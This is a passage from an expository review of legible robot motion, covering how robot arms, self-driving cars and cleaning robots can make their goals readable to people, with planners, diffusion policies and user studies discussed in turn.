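Dragan adds that the game would describe people poorly even without these difficulties, because people don't make everyday decisions by solving games. In 2017 she reported that she and her collaborators were therefore writing the reward for communication into the robot's objective by hand, while working on ways to let it emerge from the robot's other aims. With a handwritten reward, the designer has to decide how much clarity is worth. A fixed bonus for clear movement would make the arm exaggerate every reach, even after the person had understood or left the room.

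### When people exaggerate a movement

People face the same choice between an easy movement and a clear one. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) proposes a theory of when they choose the clear one despite the extra effort. A volleyball player, for example, may exaggerate a pass to the right so that her teammates can tell early where the ball is going. She uses the same arms to pass the ball and to signal its direction, so the exaggeration must not spoil the pass.

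According to the theory, she weighs the cost of exaggerating her movement against the benefit. The cost grows with the difference between the exaggerated movement and her normal one. Pezzulo and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The benefit is a higher chance that her teammate will recognise the pass, which she estimates by simulating the teammate's inference. She counts this benefit because she wants the team to win the point, not just to make her own part of the play as easy as possible. The theory therefore predicts that people exaggerate when the partner is uncertain and the situation ambiguous, but not when the partner already knows what they will do. It also explains why people hold back when exaggerating could spoil the action, just as footballers who try to disguise a penalty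 kick sometimes miss the target.

To test the theory, Pezzulo and colleagues used data from an experiment in which pairs of people had to grasp a bottle-like object at the same moment, both at the top or both at the bottom. In one condition only one partner, the leader, knew which it would be. Leaders moved their hands higher than usual when reaching for the top and lower than usual when reaching for the bottom. A model that included signalling fitted these movements closely, whereas one without it fitted badly. The fit was best when the amount of signalling could vary during the reach, which might mean that leaders stop exaggerating once the follower has understood. But a model in which the amount can change at every moment will nearly always fit better than one in which it can't, and the researchers acknowledge that leaders may also stop because a wide path becomes riskier close to the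 object. Better support for the idea that leaders respond to the follower's understanding comes from an earlier study of theirs, in which the partner who knew the goal altered her actions and then stopped when the other became less uncertain.

How much to exaggerate a movement also depends on what the partner might confuse it with. Pezzulo and colleagues simulated reaches to the left, the centre and the right. A leftward reach had to deviate further and for longer to be distinguishable from a central reach than from a rightward one. Someone who exaggerated only enough to rule out the right-hand target would stop exaggerating too early for a partner who thought the target might be the centre. A robot reaching for one of two bottles can make the same mistake if its list of possible goals omits the crumbs between them.

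### What people can assume about each other

The theory assumes that both partners have similar internal models of movement, and so could perform each other's actions. This lets the volleyball player predict how her teammate will interpret an unusual swing. A robot and its human partner don't have similar bodies, and people's expectations of an unfamiliar machine can differ as widely as they did for HERB. People may take a robot arm's movement for a mechanical limitation when they would see the same movement in a human arm as exaggerated.

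Some direct evidence suggests that people find machines harder to read. In *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians* (2020), ten people encountered a manually driven vehicle and an automated one, then rated how well they had understood what each intended to do. Most ratings for the manually driven vehicle were "mostly understood" or "fully understood", the two highest options, while most for the automated vehicle were "neutral" or "mostly understood". The difference was statistically significant, but a study of ten people gives little indication of how large the gap would be on an ordinary street.

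People also understand one another through conventions that a robot may be unable to recognise. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two models of cleaning robot for six hours at a large European airport. In one scene, three people were queuing at a café when a robot turned towards the gap between the first and second of them. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him stepped back, which opened a way through. The robot stopped and wiggled slightly while everyone stared at it. The second person widened the gap further. The robot turned its steering wheel fully to the right, then fully to the left, and went round the other end of the queue, so the third person had to get out of its way too.

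Someone walking through the airport would have seen at a glance that these people were waiting to be served and that there was nowhere to go beyond them. The people in the queue assumed the robot had a reason to come through and made room for it, but it did not respond. Brown and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the robot never having done the things travellers do. Travellers know why others guard their bags or wait outside the toilets because they have done so themselves.

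### Movement that people read anyway

A robot's motion gives people an impression even when it isn't designed to communicate. Dragan and her collaborators found that the timing of an arm's motion affected how confident people thought the robot was and how heavy they thought its load was. A planner may slow the arm down to stay within its motors' limits, and the person at the table may think the robot is unsure which bottle to pick up.

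A pause can be harder to interpret, since a robot may stop to let someone pass, to avoid a collision, or because it cannot work out what to do next. *The Halting Problem*, by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examines 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the encounters, in which a family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street in the United States with no pedestrian crossing. The car slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car moved off and they jumped back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

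Under the observer model, a car that is giving way and a car that is stuck are about equally likely to stop at the kerb, so the stop alone should hardly have changed the family's belief about which it was. But people have met thousands of human drivers, and one who stops beside you and waits is nearly always letting you cross. The family probably started with that expectation, and every second the car stood still would have strengthened it. According to Brown, the car stopped to avoid hitting them but could not interpret their signals. The adults waved in response to the car slowing down, and the car gave no sign that it had detected the wave.

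Brown and colleagues saw something similar at the airport. A couple and a mother with a child were walking across a hall when a cleaning robot crossed in front of them. It would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going, but it stopped directly in their path. Everyone stopped. After a few seconds, with the robot still not moving, the couple went round one side and the mother and child went round the other. Just then the robot started moving again, towards the mother and child, and she had to pull the child almost into a run to get past. As they hurried away, it turned slightly towards them.

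More recent filming in the United States shows the same problem at four-way junctions, where drivers work out among themselves who goes first. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes self-driving cars that drive up, stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they start just as another car does, and stop again. Human drivers avoid most of these stand-offs by treating a slight roll forward or a slight slowing as a sign of what the other car will do. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, writes that drivers combine such movements to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. This settles which of the game's equilibria they are in. Hannah Pelikan, who studied self-driving shuttle buses for the same project, argues that stopping is not always the safe option, because human interaction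 has no "time-out mode". If people make room for a robot, she thinks it should accelerate quickly and take the opportunity.

Single encounters cannot show how often this happens. Enthusiasts chose which of their car journeys to upload, and the airport researchers picked the clips that showed the robots' distinctive behaviour most clearly. The researchers also stress that the robots mostly avoided collisions and caused only brief delays. A car can confuse people without being dangerous overall. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo taxi and in which somebody was hurt or an airbag went off. Mistakes by other drivers seem to have caused most of them. When the taxis made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, for instance by stopping in the wrong place. Waymo estimates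 that its vehicles have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and the reporter found the crash reports consistent with the company's claims. Unreadable stops therefore seem to cause mainly delay and confusion, with an occasional serious accident.

Controlled experiments show that people can also disagree about what the same movement means. *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) describes a car that stood still or crept along, accelerated briefly when a participant came to the kerb and looked at it, and then returned to its earlier speed. Participants split between two interpretations, and they trusted the car less than one that yielded in the ordinary way. This is an extreme case, because the researchers designed the movement to violate social expectations, but a car that hesitates and restarts at a junction moves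 quite similarly, though not by design.

### Is there a hidden intent to reveal?

All the explanations so far are based on the assumption that the robot has an intent that its movement fails to reveal. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, thinks this misdescribes much of social life. He objects to three assumptions that he finds across robotics, including in research on legible motion. The first is that meaning travels outwards from a hidden mental state into behaviour. The second is that people understand behaviour by inferring that state, when they could also understand it by taking part in the interaction. The third is that the behaviour and its context already contain the whole meaning, so a passive onlooker could work it out.

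Jung draws on ethnomethodology and conversation analysis, which study in detail how people make sense of each other moment by moment. In his view, a gesture has only "meaning potential". It is likely to mean certain things, but its actual meaning depends on how the other person responds and what happens next. A raised hand becomes a greeting when somebody greets back. Likewise, the car's stop would have become an offer to the family if they had stepped out and the car had stayed where it was. Jung concludes that a robot should treat each of its actions as a probe, watch how people take it, and be ready to correct a misunderstanding. He does not want robots to stop inferring mental states, but he expects those that rely on it to reach a limit in the social situations they can handle.

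Some evidence fits his account well. In *From Passersby to Placemaking* (2026), an automated vehicle used light patterns to reinforce the message that it was stopping. Fourteen participants found this reassuring, but some thought the vehicle was asking them to let it pass, even though they had learned beforehand that its pulsing light meant it was yielding. So people read even a signal meant only to inform in more than one way. Field researchers have also found that people do much of the work of making encounters with robots go smoothly. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) describe delivery robots as being "granted passage" by people on the street. In *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the same researchers argue that humans contribute considerable work to achieve something that looks like collaboration. If everyone steps aside for a delivery robot, its safe arrival does not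 show that anyone understood where it was going.

The case against inference is weaker. Jung cites a 2016 study of autonomous cars by Sadigh and colleagues as proof that a car can handle traffic by modelling social dynamics instead of internal states. But Dragan, who co-wrote that study, explains that the car predicted a driver's response from a model of what the driver wanted. The researchers built this model with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the preferences that would explain someone's observed behaviour. In related work, the car also estimated a driver's style during the encounter by moving a little and watching the reaction. These cars do use their actions as probes, and one even started to back up at a junction to let a driver go first, but they do so by estimating the driver's internal state.

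People can also understand a movement without taking part. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants only watched videos, yet they guessed the goal slightly better when the path was bent to make it more legible. That improvement should not have appeared if a reach had no meaning until somebody responded to it. If Csibra and Gergely are right, legible motion also doesn't require people to believe that robots have minds.

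The objection is stronger for the car at the junction than for the arm at the table. The arm has chosen its bottle before it moves, so its path can reveal that choice. A car at a four-way stop may not have decided whether to go first, because its decision depends on what the other driver does. In *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, Vesper and Sevdalis (2020) make a related distinction between movements that highlight someone's intention for an observer and movements that help partners predict each other in real time. The best reply for an inference-based account is that the hidden quantity an observer infers can be the car's conditional plan. A pedestrian can believe, with more or less confidence, that the car will wait for as long as they keep walking, and its continued waiting can confirm that belief. A model that only lists fixed destinations leaves out such conditional plans.

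The videos of cars and cleaning robots cannot settle the dispute. These robots neither made their plans clear nor adjusted to people's responses, so either account could explain the trouble people had with them. A better test would vary legibility and responsiveness separately. Some participants would meet a robot that took efficient paths, and others would meet one that took legible paths. Within each group, the robot would either respond to the participant or exactly repeat its movements from an encounter with somebody else. If the movement itself conveys most of the intent, legible paths should help almost as much in the replays as in the live encounters. If Jung is right, understanding should drop sharply in the replays, and legible paths should add little once the robot responds to people.

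A robot's response to your own step is also evidence about its plan, so an inference-based account would predict some advantage for live encounters too. Researchers would therefore need to fit two models to the data. One would infer a conditional plan from everything both parties had done, and the other would predict each person's next move directly from the latest exchange of movements, without assuming a hidden plan. The inference-based account would be better supported if the first model predicted people's behaviour more accurately in new encounters, especially where the latest movements were the same but the earlier ones differed.

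## Planning motion that reveals the robot's goal

A robot arm that has chosen a bottle before it moves can take a path that shows the person which one it chose. To find such a path, its planner needs a score for how clearly any given path would show the choice. Dragan and Srinivasa built a planner around such a score in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) and described the mathematics and experiments in more detail the following year.

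### Scoring a path for clarity

The observer model predicts how sure the person will be of the true goal $G^*$ at each moment of a movement. The legibility score averages this probability over the whole path and gives more weight to the early moments:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\int_0^T f(t)\,p(t)\,dt$$

Here $T$ is how long the movement lasts, and $p(t)$ is the person's probability for $G^*$ once she has seen the path $\xi$ up to time $t$. $f(t)$ is the weight given to time $t$, scaled so that the weights add up to one. One choice is $f(t)=2(T-t)/T^2$, which falls steadily to zero because knowing the goal is no use once the hand is touching the bottle.

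A planner that maximises this score produces a path with a high $P(\text{goal}\mid\text{path})$. A planner that minimises the expected cost $C$ maximises $P(\text{path}\mid\text{goal})$ instead, so it produces the path that someone who already knew the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual quick hand, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when somebody else has to read the note.

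In the earlier example, the hand starts at (0, 0), the bottles stand at (−3, 10) and (3, 10), and one unit is ten centimetres. The straight path to the right-hand bottle passes through (0.6, 2). An alternative path swings out through (2, 2), then heads straight for the bottle. The table shows the probability the observer model assigns to the beginning of each path, on a scale where a movement with no detour scores 1.

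| Beginning of the reach | If the goal is the right-hand bottle | If the goal is the left-hand bottle | Resulting belief in the right-hand bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, as far as (0.6, 2) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Swinging out, as far as (2, 2) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The swing is less predictable than the straight line because it is less probable whichever bottle the arm is reaching for. But it is about four times as probable under one goal as under the other, and only that ratio affects the person's belief. The whole path is 4.5 centimetres, or about 4%, longer than the straight one. The comparison slightly overstates the swing's advantage, since the hand has travelled further by the time it reaches (2, 2). After the same distance as on the straight path, she would be 72% sure. If the hand moves at a constant speed, the legibility score is 0.70 for the straight path and 0.78 for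 the swing.

### How the planner bends the path

The planner stores the path as a list of points. It begins with the cheapest path, here the straight line, and works out how to shift each point so that the score rises fastest. It makes a small shift, recalculates and repeats, a procedure known as gradient ascent. If the person starts out thinking both bottles are equally likely, the push on a point $Q$ is proportional to

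$$f(t)\;p\,(1-p)\;\big(\nabla V_{\text{left}}(Q)-\nabla V_{\text{right}}(Q)\big)$$

where $p$ is her probability for the right-hand bottle when the hand reaches $Q$, and $\nabla V$ shows in which direction, and how steeply, the cost-to-go rises. The difference in the large brackets points wherever the left-hand bottle becomes harder to reach compared with the right-hand one. Near the start of the straight path, this is directly to the right. Halfway along, it is mostly to the right and slightly forward. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when she is undecided, so the planner pushes hardest on the early part of the path, where the weight $f(t)$ is also greatest.

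Moving each point on its own would make the path jagged, so the planner spreads every shift over the neighbouring points. For the path as a whole, one step is

$$\xi_{i+1}=\xi_i+\tfrac{1}{\eta}M^{-1}\nabla\text{Legibility}[\xi_i]$$

where the matrix $M$ does the smoothing and a larger $\eta$ means a smaller step.

After enough steps, the path bulges out to the right, much as a person exaggerates a gesture. Exaggeration is one of the twelve classic principles of animation, and some earlier robotics work had built such principles into motion by hand. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner bends the path only because bending raises the probability of the correct goal, not because it has a rule about exaggeration. It bends the path further when the goals are close together, and shifts the bulge later if $f(t)$ gives later moments more weight. It may also steer closer to an obstacle than people expect,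 if that helps to separate the goals. A designer who used the method near people or glassware would therefore also want to enforce a minimum clearance.

Exaggeration doesn't help when there is another possible goal on each side of the intended one. Suppose a third bottle stands at (0, 10), between the other two, and the arm wants that one. When the hand has gone straight ahead to (0, 2), the person gives the middle bottle a probability of 0.36, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess. If the hand were ten centimetres further right, at (1, 2), that probability would fall to 0.34, and she would favour the right-hand bottle at 0.44. The straight path is therefore the clearest, although she is still only 42% sure when the hand is halfway.

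The method also has practical limits. Gradient ascent stops at the first path that no small change can improve, which may not be the best path overall. Dragan and Srinivasa found that different starting paths led to different results. The planner also needs the cost-to-go from every point on the path to every goal. On an open table, a simple formula gives these costs, but for an arm with many joints among obstacles, finding each one means solving a separate planning problem. A rough estimate may be good enough. For instance, if it overstates the cost of reaching both bottles by the same amount, the errors cancel and the person's predicted belief doesn't change.

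### Limiting the exaggeration

If the planner optimizes only for legibility, it exaggerates the motion more and more. The next table compares swings through points further and further to the right, each followed by a straight line to the bottle.

| The path passes through | Belief in the right-hand bottle at that point | Extra length compared with the straight path |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 2), the straight path | 0.60 | none |
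| (2, 2) | 0.80 | 4% |
| (4, 2) | 0.93 | 20% |
| (8, 2) | 0.98 | 69% |

The last swing makes the path more than 70 centimetres longer, though the arm had only about a metre to go. It is still the clearest of the four in the observer model. In their example, the observer expects the robot to minimise the sum of squared speeds, and Dragan and Srinivasa proved that moving the hand further from the wrong goal can always raise the score. The path can therefore become arbitrarily unpredictable. The model leaves out that a real person would by then suspect a malfunction.

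Their solution is to maximise legibility only among paths whose expected cost stays within a limit, $C[\xi]\le\beta$. They call this set of paths a trust region because it is where they trust the observer model. Inside the region, each step works as before. Once the path reaches the limit, the planner removes the part of the step that would raise the cost and corrects any overshoot. This is equivalent to climbing $\text{Legibility}-\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ penalises unpredictability and stays at zero until the path reaches the limit. In the table example, a limit of 11 units allows the swing through (2, 2) but rules out the one through (4, 2).

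To test whether people need such a limit, Dragan and Srinivasa made animations of a dot moving towards one of two goals, with one path for each of seven limits. The tightest limit allowed only the efficient path. The other six doubled each time, from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses after removing incomplete ones and those from people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one animation, slowed to 28 seconds, and stopped it when they recognised the goal. The scoring was the same as in the study with the dot, HERB and the human.

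The size of the limit explained about 20% of the variation in scores (η² = .2). That is ten times as much as the type of path had explained in the three-character study, although this test used only the simplest character. Every limit from 20 upwards produced significantly better scores than the efficient path, and the average peaked at 40. Scores did not fall significantly at higher limits, even at 320, although the researchers had expected them to.

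The timing of people's answers suggested a reason. At the widest limit, most people either stopped the animation very early or waited until the end, when the dot was arriving anyway. Those who stopped early never saw the strangest part of the path. So in a follow-up, 90 people watched the whole first half of a path before naming the goal and rating their confidence. They did better, and were more confident, with the path planned for a limit of 40 than with either the efficient path or the one planned for 320. People who saw the path for 320 were also significantly more likely to believe the dot was going to neither goal.

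The evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people comes from the follow-up, not the main test. The figure of 40 applies only to that dot in that scene, because it depends on the units of the cost and the positions of the goals. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the limit from each user or setting it according to how ambiguous the efficient path is. They also expect human reaches to need a tighter limit, because even slightly odd ones seemed to make people hesitate.

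### Do curved paths beat straight ones?

Other researchers have questioned whether bending the path is the best way to make a reach clear. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study that compared "simple", "curved" and "straight" reaches. The simple and curved reaches corresponded to Dragan and Srinivasa's predictable and legible ones. The straight reaches conveyed intent better than the curved ones. In 2016, Bodden and colleagues compared the motions from both lines of research and found that none was best overall. Simple and straight reaches could be as clear as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot was.

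Kebüde and colleagues first studied people, asking fourteen participants to reach for one of two bottles standing five centimetres apart. In one condition, the experimenter sat opposite and worked on his laptop. In the other, he watched, and participants tried to show him which bottle they wanted using only the movement of the reach. When trying to communicate, they took 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650. They also opened their hand to its widest earlier in the reach, and often changed their grip, for instance by grasping the further bottle from above. Hardly anyone exaggerated the path of the reach, except in some arrangements where one bottle partly blocked the other.

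Two people in the pilot study did exaggerate their reaches, but both already knew about the research, which suggests that testing legible motion on colleagues can mislead. The camera could not detect small deviations, so other participants may have exaggerated slightly. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people who were trying to communicate deviated by at most 1.6 centimetres. The planned reach through (2, 2) takes the hand 14 centimetres to the right of the straight path, so if people do bend their reaches, they bend them far less than the planner does.

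The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm. Thirty people watched videos of it reaching for one of two objects and stopped each video when they thought they knew which one. A lower score meant that people had guessed correctly after a smaller share of the video.

| Cues in the robot's reach | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.629 |
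| Changed grip | 0.515 |
| Exaggerated path and changed grip | 0.493 |
| Slower movement and changed grip | 0.460 |
| All four cues, including early hand opening | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made people worse at guessing. Combining it with a changed grip seemed to help slightly, but the improvement was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. One possible explanation is that people see a practical reason for a wide swing when the hand turns to grasp a bottle from the outside, but see wasted effort when the same swing ends in an ordinary grasp.

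The experiment did not directly test Dragan and Srinivasa's planner. Kebüde and colleagues based the robot's movements on those of one participant from their first experiment, and did not calculate how far to bend the path to suit an observer. They also point out that people watched on a flat screen from a single viewpoint, where depth is hard to judge, and that the arm always exaggerated in the same horizontal direction. The scoring also favours slow movements, because it divides the time someone took to guess by the length of the video. Even so, the experiment shows that exaggeration can backfire, and that a planner that adjusts only the hand's path leaves out cues people use.

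### Choosing clear actions in a sequence

A robot that fetches several objects or crosses a building makes a series of choices, and each one can reveal something about its goal. Researchers usually describe such tasks as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance of each outcome and the reward for it. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in every situation.

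*Guess what I'm doing* (2022) introduced the policy-legible Markov decision process. It replaces the usual reward with one for being clear:

$$r_{\text{leg}}(x,a)=P(\text{true goal}\mid x,a)$$

Here $x$ is the current situation and $a$ is the action. The reward is higher for actions that would be likely if the robot were pursuing its real goal and unlikely if it were pursuing any other. An ordinary solver can then find the policy that maximizes this reward over time.

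In such tasks, a robot can sometimes make its goal clear without taking extra moves. Imagine a robot on a grid whose goal is three squares to the right and ten ahead, while the only other possible goal is three squares to the left and ten ahead. It needs 13 moves in whatever order it makes them, so a planner that only counts moves rates every order equally. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an observer expects the robot to choose each of the two useful directions 45% of the time and each of the two useless ones 5% of the time. A first move forward is equally likely under both goals and leaves the observer at 50%, while a first move to the right is nine times as likely under the true goal and makes the observer 90% sure of it.

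The method is fast partly because it assumes an observer who judges each move by itself. If the robot went right and then forward, this observer's confidence about the goal would drop straight back to 50%. In Baker and colleagues' maze experiment, however, people used the earlier part of a path when the latest moves were ambiguous. A robot that plans for the assumed observer may therefore keep signalling after a real person has understood.

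*Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) starts from the agent's ordinary policy. The agent weighs its usual action against a clearer but less efficient one only when other policies would probably choose that usual action too. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) deals with observers who may not see everything the robot does. In one of its maze problems, the best route to the same goal changed when the observer had only a 50% chance of seeing the robot at each step.

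Some robots already run general-purpose planning software, which takes a description of the possible actions and returns the cheapest plan. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, show how to get legible plans from it without writing a special planner. For each possible goal, they run the software twice, once freely and once with the requirement that the plan include the actions the observer has already seen. They then compute

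$$R=\frac{\text{cost of the cheapest plan}}{\text{cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions}}$$

$R$ is 1 if the actions fit an ideal plan for that goal, and lower otherwise. In the observer model, the probability of the actions given a goal rises exponentially with $R$. Because $R$ is a ratio, a wasted step lowers it more in a short task. One extra step reduces $R$ to 0.80 when the ideal plan has four steps, but only to 0.98 when it has forty. The formula for the arm's path, by contrast, gives an extra ten centimetres the same weight however long the reach.

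Persiani and Hellström tried the method on several standard planning problems. Clearer plans were generally less efficient, and some problems allowed less improvement in clarity than others. They also needed an extra term to balance legibility against efficiency, so plans made of separate steps can become too exaggerated, just as the reaching arm's motion can. They stress that the robot should evaluate a plan using the person's idea of what the robot can do, not the robot's own. For example, taking the stairs won't show that a robot isn't going to the loading bay if the person thinks it can't climb stairs.

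Software agents have also used legible policies to coordinate with each other. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) simulated a leader and a follower collecting six food items on a grid. Only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to work out each target from the leader's moves, and neither could pick up an item alone. The paper compared a leader that moved efficiently with one that moved legibly, in 250 simulations each on grids of seven sizes.

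The follower recognised the next item sooner when the leader was legible. The gain was half a step to one step per item on grids of up to 8 × 8 squares, and about 8 to 17 steps on the three larger grids. The difference was statistically significant on every grid except the smallest (p = 0.08), although the paper's text describes it as significant on all of them. Teams with a legible leader also finished the whole task in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids, and in about the same number on the other two.

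The benefit was less consistent in a second task, where two hunters had to catch seven prey that could run away. On a 10 × 10 grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps, compared with 113 for teams with an efficient leader, but the difference was not significant on the two larger grids. Faria and colleagues suggest that an efficient leader's direct approach gives the prey less chance to bunch together, which makes up for its movements being harder to read. They propose that a leader should signal while the prey are spread out and switch to efficient moves when the prey begin to cluster.

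The follower in these simulations interpreted every move with Bayesian inference, so it was close to an ideal observer for a leader that plans with the same kind of reasoning. People are unlikely to be as consistent. The simulations show how much legibility can help a team when the observer model is accurate, and that a clear signal may not save time if the delay in making it sets back the rest of the task.

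### Clear motion learned from demonstrations

Many newer robots copy human demonstrations instead of minimising a hand-written cost function. A common method is a diffusion policy, which trains a neural network to remove random noise added to recorded movements. To act, the network starts with pure noise and refines it in small steps into a usable movement, taking account of the goal and the robot's current position. If some demonstrators reached straight for a block and others swung wide, an ordinary diffusion policy will sometimes reach straight and sometimes swing wide.

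Bronars and Xu (2023), in *Legible Robot Motion from Conditional Generative Models*, looked for a way to draw the clearest movements out of such a mixture. They reported motion 76% more legible than that of standard models which also took the goal into account, though a higher legibility score doesn't say how many more people would guess right. A later system, by Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser*, has the network estimate the noise three times at each cleaning step: once for the true goal $g^*$, once for the competing goal $g^-$ and once for no goal at all. It combines the estimates $\epsilon$ like this:

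$$\epsilon(g^*)+w\,\big[\epsilon(g^*)-\alpha\,\epsilon(g^-)-(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

The weight $w$ controls how strongly the policy steers towards movements typical of the true goal and away from the alternatives, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that steering is away from the competing goal. The weight shrinks as the movement goes on, which Bronars and colleagues found critical because it let the robot signal its goal early and still reach it reliably.

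This steering is closely related to Bayes' rule. It favours actions that are much more likely in demonstrations for one goal than in demonstrations for the other, and the ratio of those two likelihoods changes an observer's belief. The method doesn't require anyone to specify an expected cost, but it implicitly assumes that the observer expects the robot to move as the demonstrators did.

Two more recent systems let the robot vary how clear its motion is. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes one with a setting that runs from −1, the most ambiguous motion, to 1, the most legible. Shi and colleagues generated a large set of curved paths, ranked them by clarity and labelled each with its rank. One network learned to draw a path for any requested label, and a second learned to turn that path into robot actions.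 They suggest that a robot might choose more legible motion when working with someone, efficient motion when short of time, and ambiguous motion when facing an opponent.

The system in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* automatically selects when to exaggerate the robot's motion. It draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If a competing goal lies inside the ellipse, a small added network steers the motion towards the most legible fifth of the demonstrations. Otherwise, a similar network steers it towards the most efficient fifth. Switching this way avoids the drawback of a fixed bonus for clarity, and it leaves the original policy unchanged.

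The table compares both systems with an ordinary diffusion policy and with Legibility Diffuser. Shi and colleagues' scores measure distance from the wrong goal, with early moments counting more. They come from runs with the dial at 1 and one of the two blocks as the target. The style-conditioned system's scores combine a similar measure with efficiency, which counts more the further apart the goals are. Higher scores are better in both studies, but scores from one cannot be compared with scores from the other.

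| Test | Ordinary diffusion policy | Legibility Diffuser | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, reaching in two dimensions | 1.54 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Shi and colleagues, reaching in three dimensions | 3.05 | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Style-conditioned, reaching, ambiguous scene | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Style-conditioned, driving to a goal, ambiguous scene | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Style-conditioned, reaching, clear scene | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
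| Style-conditioned, driving to a goal, clear scene | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

The two new systems add control over when the robot exaggerates and by how much, but neither makes motion noticeably clearer than Legibility Diffuser does. In clear scenes, Legibility Diffuser still took long detours and scored worse than the ordinary policy, while the style-conditioned system took short paths. The style-conditioned system also ran on a real arm, where computing a movement took about five seconds, roughly as long as with the ordinary policy.

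All of these scores come from formulas. Both newer studies leave tests with people to future work, and Bronars and colleagues also measured legibility with hand-designed scoring functions. Distance from the wrong goal is a poor substitute for an observer. On the table with two bottles, the squared distance from the left-hand bottle is 77 when the hand is at (0.6, 2) on the straight path, and 89 when it has swung out to (2, 2). If the hand backed straight away from both bottles by 20 centimetres, the squared distance would rise to 153, but the person would still give each bottle a 50% chance of being the goal. A policy trained on sensible demonstrations is unlikely to back away like this, but a high score doesn't prove that anybody would understand the movement sooner. A more direct way to compare these systems would be to show people the videos and have them stop each one when they know the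 goal, as Dragan and Srinivasa did.

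## Choosing what the motion should tell people

Making a robot's goal clear helps only people who need to know the goal. The person at the table does, because she wants to take the other bottle. A person walking towards a robot in a corridor can usually see that it is heading for the far end, but doesn't know which side it will pass her on.

Suppose a person meeting a robot gains 1 point by stepping to the side it leaves free and loses 1 by stepping into its way (the numbers are invented). If she thinks the robot is equally likely to take either side, she can expect 0 points on average whichever way she steps. Learning which side it will take would raise that to 1, while learning only its destination would leave it at 0. A fact is therefore worth conveying if people don't already know it and knowing it would change what they do.

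### Destination or passing side

Goyal and colleagues compared these two facts in a hallway they built in their lab, two metres wide and just under six metres long. Forty-five people played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot always drove the opposite way, so they met it head-on every time. It moved at 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of their walking speed. Each person encountered the robot under five controllers.

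All five controllers planned by simulating 250 possible movements over the next three seconds and scoring them for progress and safety. Four also scored how well each movement communicated something. One of these four, social momentum, treats the robot and the person as a pair that rotates slightly as they pass each other. The direction of rotation shows which side they are passing on, and its strength shows how firmly they have committed to that side. The controller gives higher scores to movements that strengthen the rotation already under way.

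Participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. The last column of the table shows how long before their closest approach the robot and the person were on course to pass at least 80 centimetres apart.

| Controller | What the robot's movement signalled | Competence | Discomfort | Seconds to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | The passing side that was already emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 |
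| Adaptive side | The side the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 |
| Fixed side | A side chosen at random in advance | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 |
| No signal | Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 |
| Destination | The end of the hallway it was heading for | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 |

People rated the robot least competent when it signalled its destination. They rated it significantly lower than with the two adaptive controllers, but not significantly lower than with the fixed side or no signal. People also moved most abruptly with the destination controller, speeding up and slowing down significantly more than with any of the three controllers that signalled a side.

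The robot drove to the far end of the hallway every time, so the participants already knew its destination and didn't need it signalled. Both ends of the hallway lay on its centre line, so the clearest way to signal either one was to drive straight down the middle. The reward for signalling the destination therefore probably kept the robot in people's way. One participant complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving".

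When the robot signalled a fixed side, people settled on a way past it earlier and moved more smoothly than when it gave no signal, but they rated the two controllers equally competent. If the robot clearly signals the side that the person wants, she learns early that one of them will have to change course. The adaptive controllers avoided this by accounting for how she was already moving.

### Clear signals or good manners?

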